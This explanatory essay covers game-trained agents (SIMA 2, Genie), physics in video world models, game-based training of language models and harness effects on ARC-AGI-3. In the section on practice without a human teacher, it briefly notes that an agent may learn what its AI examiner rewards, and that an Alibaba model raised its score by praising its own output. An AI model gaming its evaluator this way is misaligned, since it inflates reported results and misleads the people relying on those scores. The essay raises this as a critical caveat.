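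## SIMA 2 and Genie 3: training one agent across many game worlds

OpenAI's robot hand practised in many versions of one simulator, with different friction, cube sizes and other properties. Engineers can also train an agent in entirely different games. It might survive as a Viking in one, run a factory in another and play a goat in a third. A behaviour that works in all of them can't depend on the rules of any one. Dota 2 alone was too narrow to teach OpenAI Five general skills, but many games together might be broad enough.

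### An agent that follows instructions

Google DeepMind is testing this idea with SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). Unlike OpenAI Five, which played to win, SIMA tries to follow a person's instructions, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, in whatever game is running. The first version, from March 2024, could follow hundreds of simple instructions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes its successor, which is built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model.

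SIMA 2 plays through the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a person:

1. It receives the current screen image, together with recent images, the instruction and what it has already written.
2. It writes a short text, which can contain reasoning for its own use, a reply to the player, and actions.
3. A program turns the actions into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements.
4. The game moves on, and the next image arrives.

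SIMA 2 has no access to the game's internal data, whereas OpenAI Five received exact positions and health. Its written reasoning helps it follow indirect instructions. When a player told it to go to the house with the colour of a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house down the street and walked there.

SIMA 2 has no explicit world model, because no part of it is built to predict the next image. It may have an implicit one, since its Gemini core has learned a great deal about how the world works and its reasoning step lets it consider consequences before it acts.

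SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky and Valheim. Most of its training data came from recordings of people's screens and key presses as they played. Some players described their actions afterwards, but these descriptions may not match what they intended at the time. The SIMA Team therefore also recorded pairs of people, one watching the game and giving instructions while the other carried them out, so that each instruction came before the actions it caused.

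For a small share of the recordings, a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue to match the player's actions. The engineers added ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general abilities. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning on tasks, each with a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a way to check for success.

### Familiar games and new ones

SIMA 2 completed 65% of the test tasks in its training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people already knew the games, and they did better when the researchers lifted the time limits, some of which were as short as three seconds. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat, such as hunting a deer in Valheim, where the player has to creep up from downwind and may then have to chase it.

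These scores come from new tasks in games used in training. To test transfer, the SIMA Team kept two games out of training: ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. Across 50 kinds of MineDojo task, SIMA 1 succeeded at only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks of 26 kinds. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

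The researchers also recruited people who had played video games but never ASKA or MineDojo. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in MineDojo. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's performance in a game it hasn't seen before is approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly. The comparison used only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory and doesn't learn this way as it plays, so it would probably compare much worse with people after an hour of play.

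### Where the transfer came from

SIMA 2's skill in new games could come from training on other games or from what Gemini had already learned from text and images. Neither seems to be enough alone. Without the game training, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, even after the researchers had worked on the prompts. SIMA 1, which trained on much the same games without Gemini, accomplished little in the new ones. But SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 also differ in other ways, including the reinforcement learning.

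To test the argument from variety directly, one could train copies of SIMA 2 on one, three and ten games and compare them in ASKA. The SIMA Team reports no such test. The nearest evidence is about SIMA 1. Google DeepMind (2024) found that an agent trained on all its games but one did nearly as well in the omitted game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. This is real transfer, but the single-game agent had much less training data, so it set a fairly low standard.

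New games may also resemble the training games more than they seem to. Many PC games use similar keys for walking and the mouse for looking around, and ASKA and Minecraft involve the same gathering, crafting and building as SIMA 2's training games. The SIMA Team therefore tested SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player clears up slime with a suction device. Following researchers' instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out how to use the device from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen, probably relying more on Gemini's ability to read than on its training in Valheim.

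Compared with the original Gemini model, game training lowered SIMA 2's scores by 8% on a programming test, 15% on competition mathematics and about 20% on hard science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, but the 20% loss seems worrying for an agent whose transfer depends partly on general knowledge.

### Practice without a human teacher

People would have to record new demonstrations for every new game if SIMA 2 could learn only from them. The SIMA Team tried to avoid this by using Gemini as both teacher and examiner:

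1. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that the agent can probably manage.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, taking into account whether the agent finished the task and whether it did unnecessary things on the way. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the teacher concentrates on the skills that are still weak.

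The researchers first ran the loop in ASKA on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 went from completing less than a quarter of them to completing all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the examiner that gave these scores also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what the examiner scores highly. Alibaba's language model for simulating software had raised its score this way, by praising its own output.

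A second experiment is more convincing because it depended less on the examiner. After practising on tasks that the teacher chose, the agent followed the researchers' instructions to work through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2, without any human demonstrations from that game.

### Genie 3: a world made frame by frame

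A studio had to build ASKA, and studios make only so many games. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), generates a world from a written description. A user might ask for a narrow canyon in Iceland with a river at the bottom, and then fly through it.

Genie 3 generates 24 images a second, computing each one from the description, the earlier images and the user's latest action. It has no three-dimensional map and no hand-written equations of motion. If the user turns away from a row of trees and then turns back, the trees are still there only because the model takes earlier images into account. It can use images from about the last minute, or roughly 1,440 images. Users can also type in an event while they explore, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character.

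Genie 3 is an explicit world model because its predictions depend on the action taken. Each Dreamer model learned a single environment, while Genie 3 covers a very large number. But Genie 3 outputs only images, whereas Dreamer's model also predicts reward. An agent in a Genie world therefore needs another source of reward, which the Gemini examiner provides.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter put a version of SIMA into several worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach. Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its goals, so it couldn't tailor events to them. The SIMA Team later found that SIMA 2 could navigate to particular places in photorealistic landscapes and streets, although it had trained only in games and research environments.

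The researchers then ran the practice loop inside Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and they tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks, so an agent can carry some of its improvement from one kind of generated place to another. But Genie 3 generated both kinds of scene, Gemini scored both sets of tasks, and most of the tasks were about navigation.

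Parker-Holder and Fruchter themselves list Genie 3's limits. Interaction lasts a few minutes, and an agent can do little directly except move around. The model also can't yet accurately simulate several independent agents in one world, so it can't produce a realistic street, where a pedestrian's safety depends on how drivers react to her.

### What followed in 2026

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the next version of Genie on 27 October, with sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Three weeks later, Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

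Genie 4 looks more realistic than Genie 3, but most of the old limits remain. Google DeepMind says on its *Genie 4* page that continuous interaction lasts around a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. Objects can still change or drift, particularly in longer sessions, and interaction between several agents is still an open research problem.

The page also describes an early experiment with robots. A Gemini model wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed each step to Genie 4 as a caption while Genie 4 generated the scene. This produces a video of a robot doing the task, not a policy that could control a real robot. The company still lists creating worlds where agents like SIMA could learn new skills as one of Genie 4's future uses. For driving, the SIMA Team points to other researchers, who trained world models on real road video.

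DeepMind has gone back to a game built by people to study worlds full of other agents. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have traded, fought and formed alliances in one shared universe since 2003. The research begins in an offline copy, away from live players. Moufarek and Bolton want agents that plan over weeks or months, remember what happened and deal with many others at once. Such agents are a long way off, because SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks and has a short memory.

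### Familiar speeds and unfamiliar ones

Practice in a generated world helps only if the world responds correctly to the agent's actions, including ones that few people have filmed. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that learns only from video can do this. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator, so they knew the exact answer.

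In the simplest case, a ball rolls across the screen at a constant speed. The researchers gave the network the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and it generated the rest. They then measured the difference between the ball's speed in the generated video and its true speed. Even a perfect video would have had a measured error of 0.010, because measuring speed from pixels isn't exact.

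A network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes inside the training range and 0.427 outside it, about 35 times as large. More data didn't fix this. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

The networks seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network only on fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. When they showed it a slow ball moving right, the network sometimes made it turn round and go left. In another, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, blue balls turned into squares and red squares turned into balls as soon as the network began generating the video.

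Such a model would be dangerous for training an agent to cross roads. Suppose nearly all the cars in its training videos drive at 30 to 50 kilometres an hour, and an agent practises crossing in front of one doing 90. If the model slows the car towards familiar speeds, the agent wrongly learns that it has time to cross.

### What variety buys

Kang and colleagues also ran what was in effect a controlled test of the argument from variety. Their second simulator had eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, which fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight kinds, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 combinations, with 100,000 videos of each, and tested them on ten combinations left out of all the training sets. People then judged which of the generated videos were physically impossible.

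| Combinations in training | Impossible videos, familiar combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the scores on familiar combinations hardly changed, and Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity.

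Variety therefore helped with new arrangements of familiar things, but more data did not reliably help with speeds outside the familiar range. When the researchers left out speeds in the middle of the range, the network could fill the gap if it was small. These results suggest that training on many games should help an agent in a place that recombines what it has met before, as most streets do. It should help much less with something more extreme than anything in the games, such as a faster car or a slipperier road.

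### Newer video models

Kang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on coloured shapes. Commercial video generators are trained on far more data, so their failures would be more informative. In January 2025, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) reported that none of eight models had a deep understanding of physics, though most succeeded in some scenes. In December 2025, *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reported that objects in generated videos fall too slowly, but that extra training on only 100 examples corrected this, even in unfamiliar scenes. The models may therefore have contained much of the relevant knowledge without applying it.

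Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, found a way to test gravity and other laws without knowing the scale of the scene or the speed of the film. They put two objects in one video and compared them. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical slopes should arrive together, for example. The score for a pair is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, in this case the arrival times. If one block takes 1 second and the other 1.5, S is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. Either block would look perfectly natural alone.

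Across eight kinds of motion, none of the six generators averaged more than 0.42, though all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. The averages exclude videos in which the motion was plainly wrong, so the generators' true performance is worse. The six included Veo 3.1 and Omni, which is apparently the Gemini model that Genie 4 uses to make its worlds look and behave realistically. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

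*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested whether three openly available video generators could produce a requested strength of gravity, bounciness or friction. In two of the three, the request made no measurable difference, and the outcome depended on the seed, the random number that starts each video. With one seed a ball always fell under one wrong gravity, and with another seed under a different wrong gravity, whatever the researchers had requested. The test scenes were very plain drawings, unlike the models' training videos, so the generators may do better on realistic scenes. Still, domain randomisation depends on engineers setting the friction or gravity of each practice run, and they can't do that with a generator whose output doesn't change with the setting.

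The best evidence on the other side comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained six video generators further on 5,206 videos of a lamp swinging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The researchers told the models how the ceiling moved but gave them no equation and no penalty for breaking physical laws. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing. Afterwards the best of them, Wan, placed the lamp to within a pixel on average, even with new earthquakes, buildings, pendulum lengths and hanging objects such as a birdcage. When the researchers changed or stopped the shaking halfway through, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

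They also tested a subtler effect. A pendulum that swings widely takes slightly longer over each swing, approximately

T = T₀ × (1 + θ² / 16),

where T₀ is the time for a tiny swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. At 60 degrees the swing takes about 7% longer. The training videos contained hardly any of this effect, because earthquakes mostly cause small swings. Yet five of the six models reproduced it after watching two seconds of the motion.

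The models did worse when they started from a single still image. Given a lamp held at 60 degrees and then released, only Wan made it swing, in three of four runs. Hunyuan, which had copied the lengthening correctly in the earlier test, left the lamp hanging in mid-air. A model can have learned a law and still fail to apply it because it can't infer from one image what happens next. An agent that enters a new scene in a generated world may face the same problem.

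These results conflict with Kang's less than they seem to. Li, Wang and colleagues started with models already trained on a great deal of video, then trained them on thousands of accurate examples of one kind of motion. So video models can learn physics well enough to generalize slightly beyond their examples, but training on general video has not made them reliable. Engineers would have to supply careful recordings of each kind of motion that matters, much as the drone racing team corrected its simulator with real flights. None of these studies tested a Genie model.

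### Would it work outside the game?

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because these models can give agents an unlimited supply of simulated environments to train in, including "what if" scenarios that help them learn to handle unexpected situations. Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes navigation, tool use and working with others as building blocks for future robots.

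Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, calls the real world "both harder and easier than video games". It is harder because a player opens a door by pressing a key, while a robot has to find the handle, grip it and pull with the right force. It is easier because gravity and a robot's own arms stay the same, while a game designer can give the player a jetpack or make the doors open upwards. A system that can handle new rules in every game has in one respect solved a harder problem than a robot faces.

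The evidence so far supports DeepMind's claim for one part of a robot's job. SIMA 2 can take an instruction, recognise what it refers to in a place it has never seen, and get there, as a robot would need to. But its training did not teach it how hard to grip or how to keep its balance, and DeepMind has not reported testing SIMA on a physical robot. The successful robots of 2026 learned to use their hands from recordings of real robots at work. An agent like SIMA might one day tell such a robot where to go and what to pick up, while a separate controller moves the limbs.

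SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 also lacks the correction that Dreamer's agent gets from real play. SIMA 2 trains on scores that Gemini gives to videos generated by Genie 3, and if cars in those videos brake too easily, nothing in the training provides evidence of the error. Zidan and colleagues leave open whether a system can learn a true model of how the world responds from passive video alone, or whether it has to act in the world and see what happens. Occasional practice in real places would provide that evidence, but on a busy road the agent would have to start with something safer than stepping into traffic.

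## Games as tests and training for language models

Game training made SIMA 2 somewhat worse at mathematics than the Gemini model it started from. But in two experiments from 2025, small language models did better on mathematics tests after practice on simple games that included no mathematics problems.

Whether a game score measures general ability is a separate question. A model could learn something useful from Snake even if its Snake score didn't predict how well it would do a job, and an unfamiliar game can be a good test even if a model learns little from playing it.

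### Snake, rotation and geometry

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, on two games. In their version of Snake, two snakes race for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and a snake dies if it hits the edge, its rival or itself. The model received a picture and a written description of a position, reasoned in writing, and named the best and worst next moves. In the rotation game, it compared two views of an object to work out whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Each game supplied 36,000 examples. The training was closer to answering quiz questions about positions than to playing a game through.

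| Test (% correct) | Before | After Snake | After rotation | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| University-level questions in six fields | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise the average of mathematics and geometry, which rose from 46.3% to 53.9% after training on both games. Most of that gain came from geometry, and the largest gain was in arithmetic questions about blocks. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while the rotation game helped most with angles and lengths. The model seems to have become better at reasoning about positions in a picture, and only slightly better at mathematics in general.

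The game-trained model also outscored MM-Eureka, a similar model trained on mathematics problems, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka got only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model got 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than ignorance of geometry. The game-trained model and MM-Eureka scored almost the same on mathematics with pictures.

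To find out what produced the gains, the researchers varied the Snake training. These scores are averages over mathematics, geometry and blocks:

| Training on Snake | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reward for the right moves | 62.3 |
| The same, without advice on how to reason | 59.5 |
| The same, but with random moves marked as right | 49.4 |
| Supervised training on the same game data | 47.2 |

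The random-move version is the most useful control. The model still had to reason in writing before it answered, but the reward had nothing to do with the game, and the gain disappeared. This suggests that writing out reasoning isn't enough without a reward for getting the answer right. The advice, which GPT-4o wrote, mattered less. Some of it was mathematical, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, but most of the gain remained without the advice.

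These controls don't show that the practice had to be a game. The more successful versions also wrote longer answers as training went on, and any puzzle with a checkable answer might have had the same effect. A fairer comparison would give an identical model the same amount of reinforcement learning on puzzles that aren't games.

### Self-play and mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play complete text games against themselves. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a version of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation. The models reasoned in writing before each move and learned only from the result. Training used about 51,000 samples, in 400 steps of 128. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science.

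| Model | Before | After supervised training on expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The two Qwen models, which were "base" models without any later training in answering questions, gained about ten points. The Llama model, which already had such training, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to reason, gained 1.4. This suggests that self-play mostly taught the base models habits that other training also teaches, such as working through the possible cases one by one. The smaller gains are a better guide to how much self-play would help today's leading models, which have all had extensive training in reasoning.

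The game results are consistent with this. Self-play raised the base model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned comparison model won 57.6% without self-play.

The choice of opponent also mattered. Training collapsed against random players. Against one fixed opponent, the model's win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5% but its test gains were smaller, probably because it was learning that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate, so the model won about half its games throughout.

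Liu and colleagues normally judged each result against the usual result for a player in the same seat, since moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses. When they removed this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With the adjustment, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The games therefore seem to have helped by rewarding the model for reasoning.

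Transfer between games is easier to find. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) trained on Minesweeper, then improved with practice at Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling through holes in the ice, even though its parameters no longer changed. Training on Frozen Lake and then practicing Minesweeper also worked. All these experiments tested transfer on written questions or other games, so they are evidence that games can teach reasoning, but little evidence about how agents would perform in physical settings such as kitchens or roads.

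### A game without instructions

Most game scores reflect both a player's ability to learn and what the player already knows. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, is meant to separate the two. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes between turns. The games have no text, numbers or familiar symbols, and no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work out how to win by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

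A player needs only basic expectations, for example that objects persist and collide and that some things act on purpose. These resemble the intuitive physics and psychology that Lake and colleagues thought a machine would need. The Foundation wants to test four abilities: exploring, building a world model that predicts future states, setting goals and planning.

To make sure that luck wasn't enough to win, the games' programmers ran random play for a million steps and required that it solve no level after the first. They also compared games in pairs. If a single program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games were probably too similar.

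The score depends on moves. *VISTA* (2026) describes how the Foundation set the human standard. It recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting them for any skill, and for each level took the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. Call this *h*, and call the agent's number *a*. An agent that matches the baseline gets full credit for the level. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for using more actions is quadratic, so the credit is

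(h / a)².

An agent that completes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times the baseline scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two testers finished every level of each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is far above an ordinary person's. About half the people who complete a level need more actions than the median. People who give up score nothing on the later levels, where the baseline comes from the stronger players who got that far.

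"Human level" can be a much weaker standard in other game benchmarks. AI GameStore's reference is the median score of people who had two minutes to play each game.

### How much the harness remembers

In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Part of the rise came from better models and part from a change in the harness. The harness is the program that shows the model the screen, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of its own past the model can see.

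After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

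This is also evidence about world models. The model played much worse when the harness removed what it had worked out about a game, so it must have been using that information. Raiman and colleagues had no comparable evidence that OpenAI Five used the information their decoders extracted from it. But the discarded reasoning contained plans as well as rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

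The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. ARC Prize has since added a second harness, the provider adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, and now reports both scores. The table combines figures from ARC Prize with those in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

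| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

ARC Prize's list omits which harness produced Fable's 97.7%, but its figures for the other three models match their adapter scores. Fable leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so which model looks best depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that memory mattered more than effort. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting with the adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness.

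How a game is presented also matters. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which stay as close as possible to the originals but replace the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model than those in the table, cleared every level of all five, and people were no longer more efficient. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. Even so, some of the early difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 probably came from reading grids rather than discovering rules.

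Results on long commercial games also depend on the harness. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8%, finished the role-playing game Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only what was on the screen. A harness that did more could read the player's exact position from the game's memory, keep a map or calculate the shortest route to a door, and the model would then deserve less of the credit. A claim that a model beat Pokémon therefore means little without a description of what the harness did.

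Pokémon is also old and popular, so a language model has probably read plenty of advice about it. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That win is better evidence that the model can handle something new, but the game is a sequel, so guides to the first one may have helped.

### A world model written during play

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a compact notation for each game it played. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts, then the exact order in which to extend or shorten them.

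In a harness that let it run code, Astra went further. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols:

1. It wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It added a program for the rules of combat.
3. It added another that modelled how the patrols move.
4. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

Astra had no separate part for predicting this maze, so it built one while playing. The result is an explicit world model with internal simulation, as defined here. This is hard to fit into the debate between LeCun, who wants designers to supply a world model, and Silver and colleagues, who expect abilities to follow from reward. A general system may not need a ready-made model of each world if it can write one when it encounters that world.

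With the provider adapter, which gives it no code sandbox, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. An agent could hardly do that by trial and error. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, but it reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

Weaker models can do much of this with good tools. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card. The agent tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without any training on the test games.

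### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games, like real-world tasks, require handling novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. This is fair, but real tasks make other demands too. After Astra's result, ARC Prize stressed that its games are tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and did not claim that Astra was generally intelligent.

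In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the idea of a mental game engine, was pleased to see a system build symbolic world models, which he had long recommended. But he called the robustness of this ability the key open question. He expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best results where a computer can check the answer.

Training on games can also make them less useful as tests. Companies can generate millions of puzzles similar to a benchmark's, check the solutions automatically and train on them. The Foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 used the colour numbering of those puzzles in its reasoning although the instructions never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation withholds 110 of the 135 games from the public, so models can't memorise those games, but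 companies can still train them on thousands of invented ones. A model that improved this way would have learned to discover rules, but perhaps only in small grid worlds with seven buttons.

### Bodies and paid work

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out physical skill. Its games pause between turns, so a model can compute for any length of time before each move, while a robot has to react before a cup slips out of its hand. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a model could control a body. A simulated body would be a closer test, but it would not show how much performance would drop on a real robot.

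The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is further from a game. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid for, and judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. GPT-6 Astra appeared almost a year later, so that figure is too old to show how today's models would do.

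A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 and badly on the Remote Labor Index without contradiction, because ARC-AGI-3 compares it with members of the public playing a game for the first time, while the Remote Labor Index compares it with professionals doing their own jobs. Most people would also do badly at a random selection of other people's jobs.

Paid work differs from these games in at least three ways that matter to an agent with a world model. Each level of ARC-AGI-3 has a hidden goal, and the game moves on when the player reaches it. A client who asks for a "friendlier" logo may not know what that means until she sees it, so the agent has to predict her reaction as well as the effect of its edits. Paid work also has no running score to show the agent that it has misunderstood. Finally, it has no undo key. An agent that sends a half-finished report to the client's customers can't take it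 back, so trial and error carries risks that the benchmark doesn't measure.

The same features make games convenient for testers. A program can score a game exactly, while a person has to judge which of two logos is better. Designers can invent a game that no model has seen and rerun it with only one thing changed, which is how OpenAI's engineers discovered the effect of memory. Rerunning a game costs little, but running the model can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they finished.

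Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to score exactly, because the designers can't list every good new idea in advance.
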